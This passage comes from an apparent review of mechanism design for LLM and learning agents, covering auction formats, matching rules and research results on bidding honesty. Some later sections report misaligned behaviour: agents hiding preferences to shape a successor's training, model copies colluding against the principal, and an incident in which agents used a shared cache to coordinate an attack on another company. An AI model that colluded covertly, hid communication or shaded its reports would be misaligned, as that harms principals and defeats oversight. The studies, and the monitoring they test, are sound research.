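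Planning ahead and modelling rivals are useless in both settings, because honesty is best whatever happens later or rivals do. The researchers suggest that prompts to do either cause harm because a model that doesn't realise honesty is best starts looking for ways to outwit the procedure. The harm was greatest for Gemma, whose ranking error rose from 2.6 percent to 12.7 percent when it had to plan for one rejection, and to 14.3 percent when it had to consider what others thought of it. One prompt about rivals did help in the auction. It stated that everyone was rational and knew that everyone else was, and asked whether all rational bidders would settle on the same strategy. This pointed the model towards a single right answer instead of asking it to predict what rivals would do.

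A risk-averse bidder in a second-price auction has the same best bid as a bold one, but the models treated risk aversion as a reason to bid less. This matters for ordinary system prompts because many of them tell agents to be careful.

The researchers also asked models to consider the worst case for each possible bid, which resembles the comparison in the OSP test. Bids hardly changed. The average error was $3.07 with the prompt and $3.24 without it. This is to be expected, because a bidder with a value of 34 gains 0 in the worst case whether it bids 34, 20 or 5. Worst-case reasoning therefore gives the bidder a reason not to bid above 34, but no reason not to bid far below it. Such reasoning works in the clock auction because the bidder compares staying with leaving at a particular price.

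Describing a sealed auction as a clock auction doesn't reliably help either. With this description, the average error fell from $3.20 to $2.24, but the difference was not significant, because Gemma improved greatly while Gemini became much worse. A principal that wants the benefit of a clock auction may have to run a real one.

### What models write and what they bid

Before each bid, the models wrote a short plan. When a plan named an amount, the bid was usually the same or very close. Most mistakes were already in the plans, and the most common was to bid a little below value to keep a profit.

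Bidding below value is sensible in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, it only makes the bidder lose some items it could have bought at a profit. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66 percent of first-price auctions, 68 percent of second-price auctions, and 60 percent of third-price auctions, where bidding above value can be profitable. It seems to have applied the same habit to all auctions, with little regard for the payment rule.

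Better bids did not come with better explanations. The safety statement reduced the average error by more than a dollar, yet none of the 600 plans written with it repeated its point that the bid doesn't set the price. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 percent but did not improve the bids.

The clock helped models whether or not they could state the rule for using it. Claude exited an average of 27 cents from its value when its plan included the rule to stay while the price was below that value, and 43 cents when its plan did not include the rule. Both averages are smaller than one step of the clock.

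The plans were supposed to be at most 50 words, so they may leave out much of what determined the bids. Even so, a principal should not rely on a model's explanation to find out whether the model understands a mechanism. The principal can easily run a few trial auctions, setting the values and checking the bids directly.

### Models that can work out the answer

*Engineering Simplicity* also tested four more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average error in ordinary sealed auctions was 3 cents. In 55 percent of its plans for sealed auctions, GPT-5 gave a formal argument that honest bidding is dominant, while no older model did so in more than 1.2 percent. The payoff tree, the safety statement and the clock descriptions had no effect on the newer models, because they already made almost no mistakes.

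One change of wording did make two models bid less honestly. The researchers described the same second-price rule as a menu, in the style of *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, with the highest rival bid as the bidder's "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.7 dollars, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.12 to 2.24 dollars. The two GPT-5 models still bid honestly.

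In 145 plans, most of them written under the new wording, Claude Sonnet 5 mistakenly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere in the range, that bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. A bidder with a value of 30 would therefore bid 20 and lose to a rival bid of 25, whereas an honest bid of 30 would have won the item for 25 and gained 5.

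The menu wording had no detectable effect on the older models' bids either. It has worked somewhat better with people. *Engineering Simplicity* cites a 2024 laboratory experiment by Yannai Gonczarowski and colleagues in which a menu description of deferred acceptance significantly improved people's understanding of why honesty was safe but had only a modest effect on their rankings.

These results weaken the original argument for OSP. Li's criterion is meant for agents that cannot compare their choices case by case, and several current models can do that for a simple auction if the rules are clear. For such a model, a sealed-bid auction may work as well as a clock auction and needs one call to the model instead of dozens.

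One reason to still prefer an OSP format is that a model must read the rules correctly to derive the right strategy. A clock bidder has fewer rules to misread, since it mainly needs to know what it will pay if it wins now and that it can leave later without paying. But bad wording can still mislead a clock bidder. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out about 49 cents from its value on average under the standard description, and $2.12 from it under a description written for bidders with related values. The researchers did not give it equally confusing descriptions of both formats, so it is unclear how much the clock protects against misreading.

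A better reason to use a clock auction is that the rules in the prompt may be false. If the auctioneer in a second-price auction can invent a rival bid after seeing the real ones, a model's proof that honest bidding is best no longer applies. Li's theorem about bilateral commitments implies that a clock auction protects the bidder even then. These experiments had no dishonest auctioneers, so they did not test this advantage.

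The evidence is mixed on whether small models, which large systems often use to save money, need more help than larger models. GPT-5 mini bid as accurately as GPT-5 and was not misled by the wording that misled Claude Sonnet 5. A principal therefore has to test the particular model it plans to use.

Models may also do well in second-price auctions because the proof that honest bidding is optimal is standard in textbooks on the subject. They are much less likely to have seen a proof for a new rule, such as a polarized menu of task trades. OSP might help more with such rules, but testing this would require a new experiment.

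### Honesty under five matching rules

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared matching rules instead of formats. Five agents, such as job seekers, each submitted a ranking of five possible partners, such as companies, and a program then matched them. The agents were copies of either GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode turned off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent could see everyone's true preferences and priorities, which made it as easy as possible to find a profitable lie. The experiment included 100 trials for each combination of five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries).

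Three of the rules were random priority, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, all of which are strategy-proof for the agents that submit rankings. The fourth, the Boston mechanism, makes every acceptance final immediately, so an agent that applies first to a popular partner and is rejected may find its second choice already taken. The fifth, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, removes applications that temporarily won a place and caused another agent's rejection but were later rejected themselves, then runs the match again. Agents can sometimes gain by lying under either of the last two rules.

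The table compares the share of honest rankings with results for people:

| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini, higher for GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |

The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance are averages across two sets of preferences that an earlier experiment used with people. The human figures for the other two rules come from experiments with different instructions, so they are only a rough guide.

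The models submitted many false rankings under the Boston mechanism, and these often got them a better partner. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, false rankings often left them worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen one would have helped. So the models misreported strategically instead of reporting honestly by default, and their judgment of when to misreport was better under the Boston mechanism.

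The appendix prints the same instructions for deferred acceptance and the efficiency-adjusted version, although the rules differ. This is probably a printing mistake, because identical prompts would be unlikely to produce the consistent difference in honesty that Hoshino and colleagues found. But if the models received the same instructions for both rules, the comparison between them is meaningless.

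### Does OSP explain the ordering?

Random priority, which has an OSP version, ranked first, ahead of top trading cycles, which generally has none. This might suggest that OSP predicts which rules models handle well.

The experiment can't directly test the effect of OSP, because the agents submitted complete rankings at the start under every rule. Even random priority isn't OSP in that format, so its near-perfect result is evidence that these models can be honest without OSP.

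Deferred acceptance produced honesty rates close to those of random priority, even though, like top trading cycles, it has an OSP version only for some priority lists. So it doesn't fit one possible explanation, that rules with an OSP version are also easier to understand in other formats.

One of the five markets provides a sharper test because all its companies had the same priority list. In that case, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both reduce to serial dictatorship in the order of the list. The two rules therefore give the same result for every set of rankings, and agents have the same incentives under both. Both rules can also be made OSP in this market.

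Hoshino and colleagues report that, with few exceptions, models were significantly more honest under deferred acceptance than under top trading cycles. The exception they name is GPT-5.2 in this market, so the difference apparently remained for Gemini. If so, neither incentives nor OSP can explain it, and Gemini must have been responding to how the mechanisms were described. To understand the description of top trading cycles, a reader has to follow chains of applications until they form a closed loop, which is harder than following a list of rejections.

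Familiarity with a mechanism may also affect whether a model chooses honestly. In their written reasoning, some models named the mechanism and mentioned its dominant strategy, though the prompt did neither. They had presumably learned this from published work on matching. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that institutions could publish clear accounts of their rules for future models to learn from. This would work better for a national school match than for a company's internal procedure for assigning tasks.

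Models were also less honest on average when the market was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, even though the preferences and rules were the same. The difference was clearest for GPT-5.2. Perhaps models associate job markets with competition and school admissions with following instructions. A principal that describes a task assignment as a contest may get less honest rankings than one that describes the same procedure neutrally.

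False rankings led to inefficient matches. If everyone is honest, top trading cycles always produces a match that is Pareto efficient for the agents submitting rankings, but in some of the job markets, fewer than half of its matches were efficient. Random priority produced an efficient match in at least 99 percent of trials in every setting.

The study also let agents negotiate for up to 30 rounds without a central rule. When the program paired them at random in each round, at most 46 percent of the matches in any setting were efficient. When agents chose whom to talk to, the results were better but depended heavily on the preferences, and in one market GPT-5.2 reached an efficient match in up to 93 percent of trials. So agents can sometimes work out an assignment themselves, but random priority was more reliable.

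### Two models in the same auction

A smaller auction experiment shows how much the choice of model can matter. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, studied agents that communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol and use tools through the Model Context Protocol. In a sealed second-price auction with three bidders, the highest bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in one of 30, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

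The item still went to the right bidder every time with both models. In Albayaydh and Zhao's example, the other two values are 40 and 65, so even a bid of 75 wins. The mistakes would have mattered if a rival had valued the item at 85. A principal that checks only whether the assignments were right can therefore miss false bidding until a rival's value is close enough to change who wins.

The study covers one auction and two models from the same family. Bidding close to 90 is also a milder failure than the figure of one in 30 suggests. Such experiments can easily go wrong, too. In the first run, Llama 4 Scout seemed less honest because a program recorded the first number in its answer as the bid, when the actual bid came last.

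### From stated values to real tasks

All three studies of language models assigned the agents their preferences. This makes honesty easy to measure, but it removes a difficulty that a principal would face in practice. An agent told that an item is worth 34 dollars can copy that number into its bid, but one choosing between code reviews and log checks may have no such number to report. If it ranks the tasks differently from one day to the next, the principal can't tell whether it lied, made a mistake or changed its mind.

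The models' choices also had no consequences, since no model had to attend the school it was matched with or do the job it won. None of the three studies had models choose tasks they would then carry out or permissions they would then use. The studies also didn't test default workloads or polarized menus, where an agent has to work out whether a trade would reduce its total burden.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran the experiment that came closest to dividing tasks. They asked three agents with private costs to agree unanimously, within six rounds, on who should do each of five tasks. The agents succeeded in one of 24 trials, and that assignment was a poor one. Albayaydh and Zhao treat the experiment as a failure, partly because their code gave the agents the same strict instructions in conditions that were supposed to differ. Even if it had worked, it would have shown little about honest reporting,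 because the agents were negotiating and no mechanism gave them a reason to reveal their costs.

A better experiment could start by measuring what each agent prefers when it has no rivals. The principal would let the agent choose one task from the full list, remove that task, and let it choose again until every task was ranked. Since the agent always gets what it picks, it has no reason to hide its favourite. The principal would repeat the procedure several times to see how often the ranking changes between runs, and would make the agent carry out some of the tasks it picked so that its choices matter.

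The same agents would then compete for the tasks under random priority. Half the groups would pick in turn, which is the OSP format, and the other half would submit rankings. If the rankings differed from the agents' earlier choices more than the picks did, and by more than the normal variation, the OSP format would be helping. If rankings and picks matched the earlier choices equally well, the principal could collect rankings and avoid the extra calls that picking in turn requires.

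## Agents that learn, meet again or share an interest

In the experiments with language models, each agent read the rules and then chose. Many bidding programs never read the rules and instead try different bids, record what each one earned and repeat whatever has paid best.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Suppose such a program bids in sealed second-price auctions for an item worth 10 to it. It bids 10 once, when the best rival bid is 12, and earns 0. It bids 11 once, when the best rival bid is 5, and earns 5. It then ranks 11 above 10, although bidding 11 never earns more than bidding 10 against the same rival bid.

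More experience corrects this only slowly. Suppose the best rival bid is 10.50 in 5 percent of auctions and is otherwise equally likely to be 5 or 12. Bids of 10 and 11 earn different amounts only against 10.50, when 11 wins at a loss of 0.50. Bidding 11 therefore costs an average of 0.025 per auction, while the payoff varies by chance between 0 and 5. The program would have to try each bid tens of thousands of times to tell them apart reliably. Even that may not be enough if rivals happen to bid higher in the weeks when it tries 10.

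An OSP mechanism prevents this mistake. Take a point where the agent could depart from honesty. Write $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the payoffs it has received after staying honest there, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for those it has received after departing. By definition, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of departing, so

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_k x_k \;\geq\; \min_k x_k \;\geq\; \max_l y_l \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_l y_l.$$

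Honesty looks at least as good as dishonesty whether the agent compares averages, worst results or just the latest ones, however few tries it has made. This holds even if rivals change between tries or react to the agent, because the definition covers everything they might do. The argument follows directly from the definition, though Li does not make it.

In 1998, Friedman and Shenker studied programs that learn to compete over the Internet while knowing very little about each other or the payoffs. They concluded that the behaviour of such programs cannot be predicted even by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. The example of the bids of 10 and 11 suggests that this is because a learner can't try two strategies against the same behaviour by the others, so it may never see a dominated strategy do worse.

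Linchen Zhang (2026; not Levin's co-author) argues in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that OSP can classify an easy game as hard. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives its own number plus 11 times the other's. Raising its own number by 1 always earns a player 1 more, so anyone who knows the rules can see that 10 is best. But picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because it earns 10 if the other player picks 0, while picking 0 earns 110 if the other picks 10. Zhang's objection is fair for players who know the rules, but the game is hard for a program that sees only its own payoffs, because they depend much more on the other player's number than on its own.

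Some programs receive more information than their own payoffs. If the auctioneer publishes the best rival bid after each sealed auction, a program can calculate what every possible bid would have earned. It then compares bids of 10 and 11 against the same rival bid, so it doesn't have to do the contingent reasoning itself.

### Why a losing bidder may never learn

The inequality allows ties, and an agent learns nothing from a tie. Suppose a bidder with a value of 5 repeatedly enters a clock auction against a rival that stays until the price passes 10. The bidder earns 0 whether it leaves early, at 1 or 3, or honestly stays until the price passes 5, so it never sees honesty do better or worse than leaving early.

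Li mentions a stricter standard from research on learning that would rule out such ties. It discards a strategy only if the strategy's best result is strictly worse than another's worst result. Neither the clock auction nor the sealed auction meets this standard, and almost no mechanism that economists study does.

Ties can have a large effect. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies programs that, over many rounds, do nearly as well as the best single bid would have done in hindsight. Two such programs bid against each other in millions of simulated second-price auctions, one with a value of 1 for the item and the other with a value of 0.5. The higher-value bidder soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. After that, every bid available to the lower-value bidder earned it 0, so it kept spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5 and never settled on 0.5. The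 higher-value bidder still won the item, but paid an average of about 0.27 instead of 0.5.

A clock auction would not solve this. Suppose a program fixes its exit price before each auction and later learns what every other exit price would have earned. It faces the same payoffs as in the sealed auction, so the weaker bidder has no more reason to settle on an exit price equal to its value.

Kolumbus and Nisan also found that owners can gain by lying to their own programs. Suppose an owner values the item at 0.4 and the rival values it at 0.5. The owner's program always loses if the owner enters 0.4, but if the owner enters 1, it always wins, at an average price of about 0.27. So a principal that makes honesty the best strategy for bidders may still receive bids based on false values. In a first-price auction, owners have no reason to lie to such programs.

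Owners also choose which model to use, how to prompt it and which tools to give it. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat these choices as a game in its own right. In one of their examples, two owners choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each picks a cheap model, and one adds a tool for looking up market prices. Both would have done better with stronger models and no tool.

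### Giving the loser something to learn from

The weaker bidder stops learning because it always loses. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) considers a case where this doesn't happen, because each bidder's value changes at random from round to round and the same bidder is sometimes the stronger one and sometimes the weaker. After an initial period of exploration, a large class of learning programs bid honestly in second-price auctions with high probability.

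In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) return to bidders with fixed values and extend Kolumbus and Nisan's result to deterministic strategy-proof auctions in general. Their bidders use a standard learning rule that gradually shifts towards bids that would have earned more. The weaker bidder keeps bidding below its value if the stronger one learns at least as fast. In many auctions, including the second-price auction, the weaker bidder does learn to bid its value if it learns faster, because it can learn from the early rounds, when the stronger bidder still bids low.

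A principal can't usually control how fast outside agents learn, but it can add some randomness. Aggarwal and colleagues show how to turn any strategy-proof auction into a nearly identical randomized one in which bidding one's true value is strictly better than any other bid. The bids of agents that learn then approach their true values.

The same idea works with a clock. In a few rounds chosen at random, the principal could run the clock for a single bidder and sell to it at a secret stopping price, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. In these rounds, a bidder with a value of 5 gains 1 on average if it stays through 5, but only 0.7 if it leaves after 2 or stays through 7. The bidder can't tell these rounds from ordinary ones, so by Li's theorem about indistinguishable mechanisms, honesty is still obviously dominant.

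These lessons cost the auctioneer money because the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder. Aggarwal and colleagues find that the auctioneer does better by starting with an auction designed for teaching, then switching to an ordinary second-price auction at a time fixed in advance. The revenue lost over $T$ auctions, compared with honest bidding, then grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, while under a single auction rule it grows at least like $T^{3/4}$. For a million auctions, these figures are 1,000 and about 32,000, ignoring constant factors.

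### Learning to leave the clock too early

The inequality also assumes that the agent plays honestly at its later moves. An agent that is still learning will not always do so.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, has reached a price of 6 and still acts at random at higher prices. Half the time it wins at 8 and gains 2, and half the time it stays too long, wins at 15 and loses 5. Staying at 6 earns −1.5 on average and leaving earns 0, so the bidder learns to leave at 6. It then gets no more practice at higher prices and may never discover that staying at 6 is safe if it leaves once the price passes 10. An owner could avoid this by training the bidder on the higher prices first.

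Zhang defines a condition called action-proofness, which requires the recommended action to be at least as good as any other at that point, whatever the agent does at its other moves and whatever the other agents do. The clock auction fails this condition, because a bidder that will stay until 15 does better to leave at 6. But action-proofness is not enough for an agent that learns only from payoffs, because the condition still compares actions case by case.

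Strong OSP, the standard for agents that cannot plan any later move, is enough for agents that learn, because it allows for any mistakes the agent makes later. Serial dictatorship and take-it-or-leave-it prices meet this standard, so a learner's records can't make the wrong action look better than the right one.

Clock auctions have a further problem if staying in them costs something. Suppose a bidder spends 0.10 on computation for each price it agrees to. If it agrees to every price from 6 to 10 and then loses, it ends up 0.50 worse off than if it had left at 6, so staying is no longer obviously best. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) trains learning bidders in such auctions. If the seller refunds the whole cost, the bidders' payoffs are the same as in a clock auction where staying is free, which would make honest bidding obviously dominant again.

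### Learners that look ahead

Some learning programs, such as those that use Q-learning, keep a running estimate of each action's value, including its effect on later payoffs. They usually pick the action with the highest estimate and sometimes try others.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had pairs of Q-learning bidders, each with a value of 1 for the item, compete in runs of a million auctions. In second-price auctions, they learned to bid just below 1. In first-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is not the best strategy, their average bid was 0.24.

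Further simulations suggested that this difference came from the winner's incentive to lower its bid rather than from the second-price auction's dominant strategy. In a first-price auction, a winner gains by bidding only just above its rival, so bids can settle at a low level again each time a bidder experiments. The winner of a second-price auction has no such reason to lower its bid. Telling first-price bidders the lowest bid that would have won made them compete much harder. The two bidders also had equal values, so neither was in the position of the weaker bidder in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations.

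Similar programs can keep prices high when they sell goods. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) starts from an earlier experiment in which Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found similar behaviour in commercial language models.

Nisan and Zerah prove that this can't happen between learners that stop using an action once some other action would have done better in almost every past round. In their market, such learners end up setting prices close to the competitive price. Q-learning isn't in this class, because it may accept a lower payoff now to avoid a price war later.

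The theorem is less useful for the mechanisms discussed here because it concerns actions that are strictly worse whatever the others do, or that become strictly worse once the others have dropped such actions. A bid of 11 usually earns exactly as much as a bid of 10, so a learner could keep bidding 11 and still belong to Nisan and Zerah's class of learners.

A principal could instead change its bidders' learning rule, but only if it trains them itself rather than using a vendor's agents. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes adding a penalty that prevents learners from settling into collusion sustained by threats.

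### When today's answer changes tomorrow's terms

Even an agent that understands a mechanism perfectly may have a reason to be dishonest if it will meet the same principal again. Suppose an agent's burden is 1 per code review and 2 per log check, and only the agent knows these values. Its default workload is 10 of each, for a total burden of 30. The principal offers to replace five log checks with five reviews, which would reduce the burden to 25.

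If the agent accepts, it reveals that it finds reviews easier than log checks. Suppose the principal overestimates the difference and gives the agent a new default the next day, of 26 reviews and 5 log checks. This has a burden of 36:

| First answer | Burden today | Burden tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the swap | 25 | 36 | 61 |
| Refuse the swap | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Accepting leaves the agent 5 better off today but 6 worse off tomorrow. It would still accept if it gave tomorrow less than five sixths the weight of today. But if the new default lasted for ten days, accepting would leave it 55 worse off overall. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The offer is OSP if the interaction ends today, and Valenzuela-Stookey's model covers only that case.

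The principal can remove this reason to refuse by promising a default of 10 reviews and 10 log checks on both days. An agent that accepts both offers never has a total burden above 60. But the two days together are still not OSP, because accepting both times leaves the burden at 60 if the other agent refuses to trade on both days, while refusing today and accepting tomorrow lowers it to 55 if the swap goes through. As with the wine and the violin, the agent has to see that the two decisions are separate.

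The days may not be separate if other agents can react. Suppose agent B will trade on the second and third days only if agent A refuses on the first. If A accepts on the first day and the swap goes through, its three-day total is 25 + 30 + 30 = 85. If A refuses on the first day and accepts afterwards, its total is lower, at 30 + 25 + 25 = 80. So a mechanism that is strategy-proof on each day need not be strategy-proof over several days.

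The simplest solution is for each agent to pick a direction of trade at the start of the period and for the principal to apply it every day, as in Baron and colleagues' scheme for child-protection investigators. The choice is then OSP for the whole period, if the agent's preferences don't change during it.

### Promises about reports and training

A promise not to reuse an agent's answers is hard to check, because the agent sees its new default but not why the principal chose it. The agent can check a promise that next month's default will be 10 reviews and 10 log checks, whatever it answers today. Li's theorem about bilateral commitments allows this kind of promise. The agent or its owner must keep a record of the promise, since a model with an empty context will not notice that its default has changed.

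A principal may have good reason to learn from past answers, for example to offer trades that more agents will accept. It can do so without weakening an agent's incentive to answer truthfully if it sets that agent's terms using only other agents' answers. This works less well with copies of one model, because a copy that cares about another has a reason to hide a preference that would give the other worse terms.

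Training raises the same problem over a longer period. A developer who sees a model avoiding log checks may train the next version to accept them more readily. The model then has a reason to hide its preference if it cares what its successor will prefer, but not if it cares only about its present workload.

Training can also teach a model to refuse even if it has no such concern. Suppose the developer rewards a model for a low burden and trains it on the two-day example in which accepting leads to a worse default. If the reward depends only on that day's burden, the model learns to accept, because 25 is less than 30. If it depends on the total for both days, the model learns to refuse, because 60 is less than 61. A company that trains its own agents can therefore affect how honest they are by choosing how many days the reward covers, but a model trained to ignore later days may do worse at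 tasks that need planning.

### Copies that value their joint result

Agents may share an interest because they have the same owner or because a developer trained them on the whole team's result. In the earlier example with three permissions, A valued the browser at 10 and the GPU quota at 9, while B valued them at 10 and 2. If A chooses first and cares only about itself, it takes the browser and B takes the GPU quota, for a joint value of 12. If they are copies that care about their joint result, A should take the GPU quota and leave the browser to B, which raises the joint value to 19.

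Li's theorem about groups doesn't rule this out, because it excludes only departures that make every member strictly better off. Here, A's own permission is worth 1 less to A than the browser would have been.

Serial dictatorship also meets a stricter standard, under which no group can make some members better off by departing from honest play without making another member worse off. If agents are never indifferent between two permissions, this holds because the first member to depart faces the same menu as it would have under honest play and picks something it likes less. Here that member is A, which accepts the loss because B gains 8.

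The theorem assumes that each agent judges its result by its own permission. Copies that care about the total have different preferences, so the choice is no longer obvious for them. If A takes the GPU quota and B then takes the database, their joint value is 9. If A takes the browser and B then takes the GPU quota, it is 12. The worst result of leaving the browser is therefore worse than the best result of taking it, so A has to predict B's choice and know how much B values the browser.

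In this example, the departure helps a principal that wants to save as many hours as possible, because it leads to the best assignment.

In an auction, the same kind of cooperation can cost the principal money. In the earlier falling-price auction, a task cost A 4, B 7 and C 9, and A did it for 6 because B dropped out at that price. If A and B have the same owner, B can leave at the first offer. C still leaves at 8, so A does the task for 8, and the owner gains the extra 2 that the principal pays. B is no worse off, so the clock auction fails the stricter standard that serial dictatorship meets.

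Agents without a shared interest can create one by paying each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that repeated second-price auctions are not stable when regret-minimising bidders can pay each other. The bidder with the highest value can pay each of the others a small amount to bid zero, and then wins the item almost for free. Every bidder gains, but this doesn't contradict Li's theorem, because the payments are made outside the mechanism.

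Agents that meet repeatedly may not need money. A could let B have the browser today in return for a favour worth 2 to A tomorrow. Both would be better off as long as B gives up less than 8 to do the favour.

### Can language models coordinate in practice?

An agent that values the joint result still has to work out what the others will do. Language models can be surprisingly bad at this in studies, although newer models have done much better in some settings.

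*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to a partner with a light. The partner guesses the animal, winning 10 points for both of them if right and losing 10 if wrong. The players have not agreed what the light means, so the safe choice is to give up 5 points to show the partner the animal. GPT-5.2 did this about 75 percent of the time. When its prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 percent of the time, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. It behaved as though its copy would understand the signal, even though the light was on for both animals and so carried no information.

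In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) let newer models write programs to play cooperative games and improve those programs through practice. In one kitchen game, a program written by GPT-6 Astra scored 213 on average when it played with itself and 211 when paired with one that the same model had written separately. With an older training method, the corresponding scores were 195 and 40. Programs from different model families also worked well together. But these models had time to test their programs and were instructed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

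Coordination remains harder in long, open-ended tasks. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of identical models in a simulated world. In the hardest setting, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.5 percent on coordination, about the same as agents trained specifically for that world.

Agents may coordinate even if their principal tries to prevent it by not telling them about each other. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and a storage space that appeared private but was shared. The agents found and used each other's results, and both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another. When the storage really was private, they never succeeded.

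This coordination was useful, and it depended on a small detail of the prompt. When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in 1 of 50 trials, down from 50 of 50. But Abrahamsson and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents turned a shared software cache into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company's systems.

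*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful cooperation in simulated work such as assigning software tickets. The researchers gave two agents in a larger group a private channel and measured whether the pair gained an advantage over the others. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models when the agents were not told to collude. This is weak evidence, because increases of any size counted and chance alone would produce one for about half the models. In one private message printed as an example, an agent only says which job it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates.

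When the pair was prompted to maximise its own reward, its advantage rose for 15 of 19 models, and the group as a whole did worse. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, so their messages alone did not reliably predict their actions. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

If the principal knows which agents work together, it can treat them as one. In the example with three permissions, it could let A and B choose two permissions in a single turn. They would take the browser and the GPU quota and divide them for a joint value of 19, without having to predict each other's choices. In the auction, treating A and B as one bidder would not restore the competition between them, so the principal would still pay 8 unless it found another bidder with a cost below 8.
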